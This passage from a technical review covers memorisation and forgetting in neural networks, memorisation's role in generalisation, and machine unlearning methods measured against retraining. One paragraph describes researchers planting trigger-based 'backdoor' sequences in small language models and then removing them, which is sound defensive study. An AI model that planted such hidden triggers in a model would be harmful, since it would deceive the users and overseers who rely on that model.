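The p-value is the chance that a model unrelated to the training run would give a correlation at least this large. The researchers can calculate it exactly because the developer shuffled the texts, so their order is unrelated to their content. With a million texts, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.001. A correlation of 0.01 is a very small effect, but it is ten standard deviations from zero, so its p-value is below $10^{-23}$.

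Because the training order is shuffled, the test needs no control model. Easy texts are as likely to come early as late, so text that the model would have predicted well anyway cannot produce a correlation between a text's position in the order and how well the model predicts it. The reference model only reduces the noise, but by a great deal. In one test of a Pythia model on 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference model and about $10^{-19}$ with one that had trained on nearly the same data in a different order.

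Kuditipudi and colleagues measured correlations of 0.001 to 0.1. They tested the final OLMo-7B on texts from its first pass through the data, which had ended 544 billion tokens earlier, and obtained a p-value below $10^{-10}$. For a later version, OLMo-1.7, the gap was 2,300 billion tokens and the p-value was below $10^{-4}$. These gaps are about 80 and 330 tokens per parameter, compared with 75 and 100 for the models in the previous section that had no measurable memory left.

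The correlation does not show that every text left a trace, since it would also be positive if only texts from near the end of the first pass had left one. Some of the later training repeated first-pass texts, but in a new random order, so the repetition could not have created a correlation with the original order. A much smaller model made ten passes over a set of children's stories, in a new order each time, and the order of several earlier passes was still detectable at the end.

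In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (2026), Potts, who worked on the test, shows the same effect in average losses. At step 80,000 of one training run, the loss was lowest on text from around step 75,000, followed by text from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. It was highest on text from step 100,000, which the model had not yet reached. As training continued, the averages drew close together again but stayed in order. A model that had trained on the data in a different order showed no such ranking.

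### Training order in the activations

A network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given input, can also carry a trace of when the network learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of questions and answers, one after another. Each set was about different famous people, with random strings in place of their names. They then asked the model a new kind of question about each string and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations. The probe distinguished people in the first set from people in the last with more than 90 per cent accuracy when tested on people it had not been trained on.

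The researchers then fine-tuned the model for 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, still above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The mixed training did not favour either keeping or removing the difference between the sets. The researchers had also turned off weight decay, which might otherwise have erased it.

This signal reflects training on a person rather than on one example. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, with different questions in each. Probes identified which stage had contained a particular question with only about 60 per cent accuracy, and mixed training erased that signal completely.

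### Faster relearning and early recovery

A trace that does not show in the output might still help a network relearn the example. Psychologists call faster relearning after apparent forgetting "savings". *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that studies measure savings against different baselines, including the learner's earlier progress and models that were never trained on the material.

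The measured saving in retraining depends on the baseline. Davidson and Mozer compared a network with its own earlier performance and found that each time they retrained it on an old question about coloured shapes, it needed less training than the time before. But it also learned most new questions faster as training went on, so part of the saving probably came from a general improvement at such questions.

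*Lost but not erased* (2026) makes a stricter comparison, using speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another, as a child adopted abroad might. It measured how many training steps the models needed to relearn their first language. They needed fewer than models trained only on the second language, and the researchers swapped layers between the two groups to find where in the network this advantage came from. A whole language is very different from one example, however. For the mislabelled cat, the equivalent test would be to train both the network and its control model on the image and count the steps until each reached a confidence of 0.90 in "dog".

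A network can also recover an example shortly before training on it again. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 news articles, ten steps at a time, and went through them five times in the same order. During the second round, the loss on the first article rose until about the sixtieth article and then began to fall. They measure this by a recovery score,

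$$\frac{\ell_{\text{max}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{max}} - \ell_{\text{after}}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{after}}$ is the loss just after training on the article, $\ell_{\text{max}}$ its highest value before the article returns, and $\ell_{\text{before}}$ its value just before the return. If the loss rises from 1.0 to 3.0 and then falls to 1.9, the score is 0.55. Pythia-1B recovered more than half of the lost ground in this way. When the order changed in every round, the loss kept rising until the article came back.

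The effect was stronger in larger models, and some image classifiers showed it too. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model comes to represent neighbouring articles in the cycle more similarly, so training on one also helps with the next. In support, training on an article lowered the loss on the one before it nearly as much as on the one after it. An example permanently removed from shuffled data would have no regular neighbours, so this kind of recovery should not be expected.

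### How faint traces fit with complete forgetting

Bordt and colleagues found that a model's advantage on contaminated questions disappeared, while Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the training order after far more training. Averaging over many texts can explain the difference, as with the small gains that Lesci and colleagues measured.

Suppose that, long after training on a text once, a model still predicts it better than it otherwise would, by an average of 0.001 nats per token, and that measurements of this gain vary between texts with a standard deviation of 0.1 for unrelated reasons. A membership inference test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unseen texts would correctly flag only about 1.03 per cent of the texts the model trained on. But the difference between the average for a million texts it trained on and the average for a million it did not would be about seven standard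 errors, which is large enough to detect reliably.

The trace in OLMo-7B may be just as faint. The test used 64 million tokens, or about a million short texts, and in a sample that large a correlation of about 0.006 is enough to give a p-value of $10^{-10}$. With a correlation that small, the higher-scoring of two texts from the first pass would be the one seen later in training only about 50.2 per cent of the time. This would not help someone trying to recover a particular document, but a developer who has the whole training order could still detect the trace across many texts.

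A tiny average could reflect a faint trace in every text or a strong one in a few, and only measurements on individual texts can distinguish the two. If one text in a thousand kept a gain of 1 nat per token and the rest kept nothing, the average would also be 0.001. Each text that kept the gain would be ten standard deviations above the noise, so it would be easy to detect individually. The rare sequences that Eichin and colleagues found in Pythia, which the finished model could reproduce word for word, may be texts of this kind.

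## What retention says about generalisation

Neural networks that fit nearly all their training data, wrong labels included, are among the most accurate on new data. The standard theory of generalisation (doing well on new data) would not predict this, because it holds that memorising odd examples, such as one rare text, makes a network more complex without making it more accurate. Feldman proposed an explanation in which some of these memories are necessary for that accuracy.

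### Why memorising rare examples can help

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different breeds of cat photographed in different ways. A few are common, but many are so rare that they appear only once in the training set. If a network cannot work out the label of such an example from the rest of the data, it has to memorise the label to get the example right, and this will probably also help with new examples from the same subpopulation.

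The benefit of memorising a subpopulation's only training example depends on how common the subpopulation is. If it makes up about $1/n$ of all data, memorising the example lowers the test error by about $1/n$. If it is a thousand times rarer, the gain is negligible. A single example looks the same in both cases, so a training algorithm that avoids memorising the useless examples will also fail to memorise the useful ones.

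Feldman's main theorem puts a price on this:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[m_1], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the expected test error, $\text{opt}$ is the lowest that any algorithm could reach, and $m_1$ is the number of once-only training examples that the trained model gets wrong. The averages in $\tau_1$ run over the possible frequencies $\alpha$ of a subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation given that it appears exactly once.

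For example, Feldman takes 50,000 training examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. Getting all of these examples wrong would add 8 percentage points to the error. With ten equally common classes, guessing would get a tenth of them right, so the increase would be about 7 points, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15 per cent.

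The result depends on how the data is distributed. If hardly any subpopulations have a frequency near $1/n$, memorising single examples gains almost nothing. The result also requires that what a network learns from one example carries over to the rest of its subpopulation. Feldman proves this for certain linear classifiers and argues that it is likely for deep networks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

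Even a doubtful label can be worth memorising if the example is the only one in its subpopulation and the label is more likely to be right than any other. If the subpopulation has many other examples, the network can infer the right label from them, and memorising a wrong one may do harm. In the introduction's table of invented photographs, the confidence gap of 0.65 on the rare breed is probably useful, while the larger gap of 0.88 on the mislabelled cat is useless or harmful. High confidence or a large gap alone is therefore not enough to judge whether the network has learned well.

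### Taking the memorised images away

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory with the same networks that gave them their memorisation scores, 4,000 for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Each had trained on a random subset of the data, so the networks also show how much training image $i$ affects test image $j$:

$$\text{infl}(i,j) = \Pr[\,j \text{ correct} \mid i \text{ included}\,] - \Pr[\,j \text{ correct} \mid i \text{ left out}\,]$$

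They then looked for pairs of one training image and one test image from the same class, in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
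| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

The CIFAR-100 pairs contained 964 different training images. When Feldman and Zhang left these out and trained new networks, test accuracy fell by 2.46 percentage points, about as much as when they left out 11,000 random images. Nearly all of the drop came from the affected test images, where accuracy fell from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent. More generally, leaving out highly memorised images reduced accuracy more than leaving out the same number of random ones, probably because most random images are easy and add little.

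Part of this benefit is an artefact of how the images were collected. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100. Recognising a near-copy in the test set is weak evidence that a network can classify really new photographs. But more than 80 per cent of the influences were below 0.4, and most of these were between training and test images that looked alike but did not come from the same series.

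Most memorised images showed no such effect. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had scores above 0.25, and the 964 influential ones were about a twentieth of these. The others may have helped too little to detect, or helped only with subpopulations missing from the test set. Many may not have helped at all. The theory allows for this, because an algorithm that cannot distinguish useful examples from useless ones has to memorise both.

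Methods that suppress memorisation across the whole training set provide further, less direct evidence. Training with differential privacy prevents a network from memorising individual labels, and Feldman cites a case in which it lowered accuracy on house-number digits from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) used a penalty against memorisation while training a transformer on a version of ImageNet in which some classes were deliberately made rare. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images, while the effect on larger classes was mixed. Both methods may also have disrupted ordinary learning, and the theory concerns single examples rather than classes with dozens of images.

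The evidence for text is more mixed. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the long-tail theory on language tasks, and later researchers cite it as confirmation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can also combine memorised rare features to handle new cases. But for large language models, *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) lists several studies that link memorisation to worse generalisation in logic, mathematics and programming, and one in which memorising wrong labels did not harm factual reasoning.

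### Larger classifiers

Larger networks do not always memorise more, which suggests that networks do not memorise simply because they have spare capacity. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) estimated memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 for ResNets with 8 to 110 layers, using 400 random subsets of the data. The average score rose with depth up to 20 layers and then fell slightly.

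The 20-layer networks already classified nearly all their training images correctly, so only their accuracy on held-out images, which the score subtracts, could still improve. On ImageNet, the networks never reached that level of training accuracy, and the average score kept rising with size.

A network can therefore have a high average score and still generalise well. Suppose one network correctly classifies 80 per cent of its training images and 75 per cent of new images, while another correctly classifies 100 per cent and 78 per cent. The second network's average score is 0.22, compared with 0.05 for the first, but it is the better classifier.

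The average score on CIFAR-100 fell slightly, but the scores of individual images changed in both directions. Larger networks had more images with scores near 0 and also more with scores near 1. The score increased with network size for 17.5 per cent of the images and decreased for 14.5 per cent. Most of the other scores either hardly changed or rose and then fell. The images that larger networks memorised more were often ambiguous or mislabelled, such as a picture labelled "sunflower" that also contains a bee.

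Lukasik and colleagues found that networks can generalise without many of these memories. They used distillation, in which a small network learns to match a larger one's outputs. Small networks trained this way memorised less and classified new images better than those trained on the labels alone. When a 32-layer network was distilled from a 110-layer one, 97 per cent of the images whose memorisation scores fell were of the kind that larger networks memorise more.

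This is compatible with the long-tail theory, because a wrong or ambiguous label is not worth memorising when the data has plenty of similar images with better labels. It does not prove that the lost memories were harmful, because distillation changes what the network learns about every image, so the better accuracy could have another cause.

### Completing text without training on it

A network can also be confident about a removed example because similar examples are still in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with text that a model appears to have memorised.

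Researchers trained language models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 documents. They deleted these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch as a control for the deleted text.

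When the researchers deleted only exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40 per cent of the sequences word for word. They also tried stricter filters, which deleted any passage that shared a shorter run of tokens with a memorised sequence. With a limit of five tokens, the new model still completed about 1 per cent of the sequences. But this filter removed 31 per cent of the training text, compared with 0.05 per cent for the exact filter, so it also removed a lot of unrelated text.

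Liu and colleagues took a random sample of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of each one in the data. Many came from templates, such as web pages that introduce every surname's history in the same words. The sequences that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the design with 1,000 memorised sequences in OLMo 2 1B, and software licences and other standard wording were again prominent among the text the model could complete.

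A model can learn to reproduce a text even from near-duplicates that contain no long stretch of the original. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts that the models could hardly have trained on and made as many as 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing about half of the tokens at random. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete an original word for word, because each copy contained some of the tokens missing from others.

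The 40 per cent figure does not carry over to other models because it depends on how repetitive the data is, how much text the model has to complete, and what counts as the same example. A near-copy with one word changed may contain the same personal detail, so deleting one version may leave that detail in the data.

### Useful and harmful memories

Pruning experiments can help separate the memories that improve a network from those that make it worse. Toneva and colleagues used pruning to show that a network can do without many easy images. Maini and colleagues later used it to compare two kinds of hard image in CIFAR-10: those the network learned last while training on half A, and those it forgot first while training on half B. They left out increasing numbers of each kind and trained new networks on the rest.

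| Images left out | All labels correct | Some labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned latest | Accuracy falls more than with random removal | Not much better than random removal |
| Forgotten earliest | Accuracy falls less than with random removal | Accuracy improves |

Late-learned images include rare but correctly labelled ones, which the network needs to generalise well, and mislabelled ones, which make it generalise worse. This would explain why leaving out late-learned images harms generalisation when the labels are clean, and why the gains and losses roughly cancel when some labels are wrong. Images that the network forgets early tend to conflict with the rest of the data, so removing them does little harm even when their labels are correct.

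Maini and colleagues also trained a network on 50,000 images made by a generative model, continued training it on real photographs, and noted which generated images it forgot first. Training a new network without those images improved its accuracy on real photographs by up to 10 percentage points when the generator was DCGAN, an older model, and by less than 2 points when it was a diffusion model, whose images were probably closer to real ones. Forgetting time had an advantage over learning time here, because only the second phase of training, when forgetting was measured, used real photographs.

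Together with the long-tail theory, these results suggest that continued training removes some harmful memories by itself. A network quickly stops giving a wrong label when many neighbouring examples have a different one, and in these cases memorising the wrong label was useless. But the new networks in the pruning experiments never trained on the images that were left out, so those experiments measure the value of having an image in the training set. That may differ from the value of remembering it after its removal.

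### Whether a useful memory has to last

In the long-tail theory, only the finished model's answers matter. If a network memorises its one photograph of a rare breed and later forgets it, its error on that breed should return to that of a network that never trained on it. By this reasoning, remembering rare examples through later training should help the finished model.

The reasoning assumes that the network's answers on the removed photograph and on the rest of the breed stay linked, but they might not. After much further training, the network could remain confident on the photograph because it recognises an incidental detail, such as the pattern on a sofa, and yet no longer recognise other cats of that breed. It could also lose the label of that one photograph but keep features that help it with the breed.

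Research on continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in sequence, comes closest to testing this. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each. They had already estimated memorisation scores from ordinary training on the whole dataset, and they selected training images that scored above 0.25. The network continued to train on earlier examples stored in a replay buffer, which could hold 500 images.

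Accuracy on the high-score images fell sharply over the next two tasks, then declined at about the same rate as test accuracy. When the network kept access to all earlier data, accuracy on these images stayed high. With a method that stores no old images, it fell considerably but not straight to zero, which Kozal and colleagues take as a sign that some trace remained. But a control model trained on other images from those classes might also have classified some of them correctly.

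A memorisation score from ordinary training may not show what a network memorises when it learns tasks in sequence. A simple classifier trained on features that the network had learned from other tasks could correctly classify many of the images with high scores.

Kozal and colleagues then tested which images are worth keeping in the buffer, using learning time as a substitute for the memorisation score. The table gives the final test accuracy over all tasks with a buffer of 500 images.

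| Images kept | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 55.2% | 22.1% | 6.4% |
| Learned earliest | 56.0% | 25.9% | 7.9% |
| Learned in between | 56.0% | 23.6% | 7.1% |
| Learned latest | 41.2% | 17.3% | 5.2% |

Keeping the late-learned images was clearly the worst choice, although leaving such images out had hurt performance in the pruning experiments. The number of typical images available probably explains the difference. Thousands remained after pruning, but a buffer of 500 images has room for only five from each CIFAR-100 class by the end, so each one has to represent its class well.

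Storing late-learned images hurt accuracy less in larger buffers, but never clearly improved it. When Kozal and colleagues reserved a tenth of a 10,000- or 20,000-image buffer for them, accuracy rose by 0.05 to 0.36 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs.

These experiments largely do not test whether lasting memories are useful. The network keeps training on the images in the buffer, so they are not removed examples. A gain on a few rare subpopulations would barely change average accuracy over all test images, and selecting images by learning time mixes rare ones with ambiguous and mislabelled ones. The more recent *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) trains models on 100 tasks in a row but deliberately tests them on the questions they trained on, so it cannot show whether remembering those questions helps with new ones.

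None of these studies runs a direct test, which would need a dataset with known rare subgroups. Researchers would train a network on a few images from each subgroup, then leave those subgroups out of all later training. They would compare the network with a control model on both the removed images and new images from the same subgroups. If the network's advantage over the control faded together on the two sets, keeping the memory would be worthwhile. If the network stayed confident about the removed images but did no better than the control on the new ones, the memory would no longer serve any purpose.

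## Whether more training, or anything short of retraining, deletes an example

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased under certain conditions. Ding, Sharma and colleagues cite this "right to be forgotten" as a reason for research on unlearning in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024). Copyright law may also require deletion. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of nine song lyrics, because simple prompts made the models output the lyrics. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing them in the models and in their output (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, 2025), but the judgment was not final. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court considered it irrelevant that a model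 stores text as probability values rather than as a plain copy.

In 2026 the same court ruled against the music generator Suno and compared its model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that a British court had taken a different view. In a related case before the EU's Court of Justice, Szpunar (2026) advises the court in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that training a language model involves acts of reproduction. But he considers the questions about training hypothetical in this case, so the court may leave them open.

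### The retraining standard

The Munich rulings depend on what a model can reproduce. Unlearning research uses a stricter standard, under which the result should match a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Two retraining runs with different random seeds give different weights, so the comparison is between distributions of models. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, use a definition modelled on differential privacy. A method is an $(\epsilon,\delta)$-unlearner if, for every set $B$ of possible models,

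$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in B] \le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[\text{retrained} \in B] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, a result that occurs in 10 per cent of retraining runs must occur in between 9.05 and 11.05 per cent of unlearning runs. Unlearning is exact when both numbers are zero.

The retrained model is a control model for the whole forget set, so the standard is to match its confidence on deleted examples, even when that confidence is high. The control model gives the introduction's typical cat a confidence of 0.97, so a method that lowers this to 0.50 fails the standard.

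For most methods, nobody knows the values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ on a deep network. Researchers instead compare the unlearned model with a retrained one on accuracy and on how often a membership inference test flags the deleted examples.

### Continuing to train on the retain set

The simplest method is to continue training without the forget set and let the network forget passively. Ding and colleagues explain mathematically why this can fail. They study linear regression with more weights than examples, where training can fit every example exactly. Original training finds the shortest weight vector $w_o$ that fits all the data, and retraining finds the shortest one that fits the retain set. Fine-tuning starts from $w_o$ and finds the nearest weights that fit the retained examples it uses:

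$$w_t = \arg\min_w \lVert w - w_o \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad X_t^\top w = y_t$$

Here $X_t$ and $y_t$ are the inputs and labels of those examples. Since $w_o$ already fits them, the nearest solution is $w_o$ itself, and fine-tuning changes nothing. The loss on the forget set stays at zero, whereas a retrained model would normally make errors there. The two-weight example in the section on why memories persist kept its trace for the same reason.

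Ding and colleagues get the same result when the forget set and retain set share features. A retrained model can then predict part of the forget set from the shared features, but the fine-tuned model still fits all of it.

The proof assumes squared loss and no weight decay, so a classifier might do better. Ding and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 after fine-tuning it for about two and a half minutes, whereas retraining took 82 minutes. The last two columns give the share of the forget set that a membership inference test classed as images the network had not trained on.

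| Forget set | Accuracy on it, retrained | Accuracy on it, fine-tuned | Classed as untrained, retrained | Classed as untrained, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random CIFAR-10 images | 94.2% | 99.8% | 13.9% | 1.7% |
| Random CIFAR-100 images | 75.3% | 99.9% | 49.7% | 5.7% |
| A whole CIFAR-10 class | 0% | 91.6% | 100% | 40.8% |

In the first row, accuracy differs by less than 6 percentage points, because the retrained network gets most of the deleted images right anyway. The other rows show more clearly that short fine-tuning left most of the memory in place.

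Larger updates can overwrite much more. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs and chose the learning rate separately for each forget set. Accuracy on the 3,000 CIFAR-100 images with the highest memorisation scores fell from 99.9 to 12.3 per cent, not far from the retrained network's 2.6 per cent. But these settings also damaged the network's performance on other images. Test accuracy fell from 75.0 to 63.4 per cent, compared with 73.6 per cent for the retrained network.

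Continued training can also work without such damage. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, altered a small share of the training sequences for small language models. In "noise" sequences they changed some tokens slightly, and in "backdoor" sequences a trigger was followed by one token repeated to the end. They then continued training on the unaltered sequences only and checked how many altered ones the models still completed exactly:

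| Model and alteration | Completed before | Completed after |
|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, noise | 34.7% | 0% |
| Number sequences, backdoor | 99.5% | 5.2% |
| Wikipedia text, noise | 13.1% | 0% |
| Wikipedia text, backdoor | 100% | 0% |

The models did not get worse at their ordinary task. Like mislabelled images, these sequences conflict with the remaining data, from which the model learns a different continuation than the one it memorised. However, exact completion is a weak test, because a trace of the sequence may remain in the model's probabilities.

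Continued training took about an hour on the Wikipedia model. *BalancedSubnet*, which Sakarvadia and colleagues introduce, looks for weights that matter for the memorised sequences but not for others, and sets them to zero. It removed the noise in a minute and a half. On the backdoors it took 15 minutes and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, whereas continued training made it better.

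### Retraining only part of the model

Zhao and colleagues know of no exact method for neural networks that avoids all retraining, but a developer can prepare for deletion so that less needs retraining. The best-known scheme is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer splits the data at random into, say, 20 shards and trains a separate network on each. Each network receives its shard in slices, and the developer saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. The 20 networks then vote on every new input.

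To delete an example, the developer restores the network whose shard contained it to the checkpoint saved before the slice that included the example, then retrains from there without it. This removes every trace of the example, since the other 19 networks never trained on it.

Handling one deletion request takes at most a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. The saving shrinks when requests arrive together: ten requests spread at random would affect about 8 of the 20 shards on average, and a hundred would affect nearly all of them. Each network also trains on only a twentieth of the data, which can reduce accuracy. Accuracy drops most on rare examples. If the data contains one photograph of a breed, only one of the 20 networks can learn from it, and the other 19 can outvote that network. SISA therefore loses some of the memorization that a network needs, according to Feldman's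 theory.

### Noisy training with a guarantee

Certified unlearning allows the model to differ slightly from a retrained one, but puts a provable limit on the difference. In one version, the developer adds noise at every training step from the start. After a deletion request, noisy training continues on the retain set until the noise hides the remaining difference from a retrained model.

The bound by Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, given earlier for noisy training, shows how many steps are enough for this. Suppose the original and retrained weights are at most a distance of 1 apart, and the noise at each step has standard deviation 0.1. For order $\alpha = 2$, the Rényi divergence after $n$ further steps is at most $100/n$, so 1,000 steps are enough to bring it to 0.1 or less. If the weights are twice as far apart, the bound requires 4,000 steps.

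This makes every memory of the forget set fade, however strong, provided the distance limit is correct. But the noise also disturbs what the network learns from the retain set, and deep networks do not generally meet the bound's conditions. In the earlier non-convex example, where each step can multiply the distance by 1.001, the bound would never fall below about 0.2, so the developer could not certify a target of 0.1 this way.

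### Training against the forget set

Most approximate methods work on the forget set directly. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the deleted examples:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, g_S$$

where $g_S$ is the gradient on the forget set. Each pass is cheap because it uses only those examples. But nothing in the update makes it stop at the control model's confidence. Under cross-entropy loss, the update even grows as confidence falls. A method that barely changes the typical cat at 0.98 pushes far harder once its confidence has dropped to 0.50, when it is already much too low.

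Gradient ascent also lowers accuracy on other examples. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to the most memorised CIFAR-100 images, accuracy on the retain set fell from nearly 100 to 81 per cent, while the network still classified 63 per cent of the memorised images correctly. NegGrad+ limits this damage by lowering the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set, but this requires training passes over the retain set too.

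SCRUB uses distillation. It trains a copy of the original network, called the student, and keeps the original fixed as the teacher. Training increases the difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities on the forget set while keeping them close on the retain set. For the mislabelled cat, this pushes the student away from "dog", and training on the remaining cats can move it towards "cat". The student's prediction for the typical cat should change little, since it has to keep classifying similar cats correctly. SCRUB needs several passes over the retain set, which usually take far less computation than retraining, but it doesn't guarantee that the student's confidence will match the control model's.

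Relabelling methods train the network to give deleted examples random other labels. SalUn does this mainly by changing the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. Ding and colleagues instead propose protecting the weights with large gradients on the retain set, so that unlearning does less damage to features both sets share.

When the forget set was random CIFAR-100 images, the method left the network 76.5 per cent accurate on them, close to the retrained network's 75.3 per cent. But the membership inference test classed 69 per cent of those images as untrained, compared with 50 per cent for the retrained network, and test accuracy was more than 5 points below the retrained network's. Matching the retrained network on one measure is therefore weak evidence of a match overall.

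### Why memorised examples are harder to unlearn

Zhao and colleagues asked which examples are hardest to unlearn. They ranked the training images by memorisation score and built three forget sets of 3,000 images each: those with the lowest scores, those closest to 0.5, and those with the highest. They then compared each method with retraining by a score they call "tug-of-war", or ToW:

$$\text{ToW} = (1-\Delta_S)(1-\Delta_R)(1-\Delta_{\text{test}})$$

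Each $\Delta$ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained networks on the forget set $S$, the retain set $R$ or the test set. A perfect match scores 1. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on each CIFAR-10 forget set and, in the last column, ToW for the most memorised set.

| Method | Least memorised | Intermediate | Most memorised | ToW, most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
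| Retraining | 99.7% | 73.6% | 23.4% | 1.00 |
| No unlearning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.2% | 82.9% | 45.8% | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.2% | 92.9% | 85.1% | 0.33 |
| NegGrad+ | 98.3% | 88.1% | 48.4% | 0.66 |
| SCRUB | 99.9% | 69.4% | 44.2% | 0.78 |
| SalUn | 81.3% | 51.1% | 32.3% | 0.89 |

For the least memorised images, doing nothing gives almost the same accuracy as retraining, because the network can classify them from other examples. Most methods get further from the retrained network as memorisation rises, but relabelling gets closer. It lowers accuracy for every image, which helps only when the retrained network's accuracy is also low. After SalUn, the membership inference test classed 96 per cent of the least memorised images as untrained, compared with 1 per cent after retraining. Such unusual outputs might reveal that someone had tried to delete the images.

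The most memorised images are "harder" to delete in the sense that more of the memory is left in absolute terms after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning closed about 71 per cent of the accuracy difference from the retrained network on the most memorised set and 65 per cent on the intermediate one, but the difference on the most memorised set was larger to begin with.

Average accuracy can also hide mistakes on individual images. Zhao and colleagues counted how often each network's predictions differed from the retrained network's. With the most memorised forget set, they differed on 7.3 per cent of images before unlearning and 7.1 per cent after fine-tuning. These figures must include many images outside the forget set, where two retrained networks would also disagree to some extent. Even so, they give much less evidence of progress than the accuracy figures do.

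Zhao and colleagues name a second source of difficulty, which they call entanglement. It measures how much the forget and retain sets overlap in the network's internal representation, as the spread within each set divided by the separation between them:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\operatorname{var}(R) + \operatorname{var}(S)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_S-\mu\rVert^2\big)}$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the average representations of the two sets, and $\mu$ is the average over all training images. All the methods did worse on highly entangled forget sets. Random relabelling had the largest drop, with its ToW falling from 0.77 to 0.44 on CIFAR-10. Giving one image a wrong label probably also changes the model's predictions for retained images with similar representations.

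The experiment does not cleanly separate entanglement from memorisation, though. On CIFAR-10, the average memorisation score rose from 0.08 in the least entangled forget set to 0.39 in the most entangled, so part of the extra difficulty may come from memorisation.

### Treating examples by memorisation level

The differences between methods led Zhao and colleagues to split a forget set before unlearning it. Their procedure, RUM, groups the examples by memorisation score and unlearns the groups one after another, and it can use a different method for each. They tested it on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 from each of three memorisation levels. As a control, they also unlearned three random groups in sequence. The table gives the ToW scores.

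| Method | All at once | Three random groups | Three groups by memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| SalUn | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Splitting alone did not help, so the benefit came from grouping similar examples. The best result, 0.965, came from leaving the least memorised group alone, using fine-tuning for the intermediate group and SalUn for the most memorised. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ was the best choice for every group, and grouping raised its score from 0.86 to 0.92.

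The order of the groups can also matter. SalUn had nearly the same ToW in either order, but its results on the membership inference test were much closer to those of a retrained model when it started with the least memorised group. SalUn first lowered accuracy on those images too far, and the later steps restored it.

Memorisation scores take too long to calculate for every deletion request. Zhao and colleagues found a faster substitute, which is the network's confidence on an example averaged over all training epochs. Its rank correlation with the memorisation score was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100. Computing it took 17 and 8 per cent as long as retraining, respectively, and grouping examples by it also improved the results.

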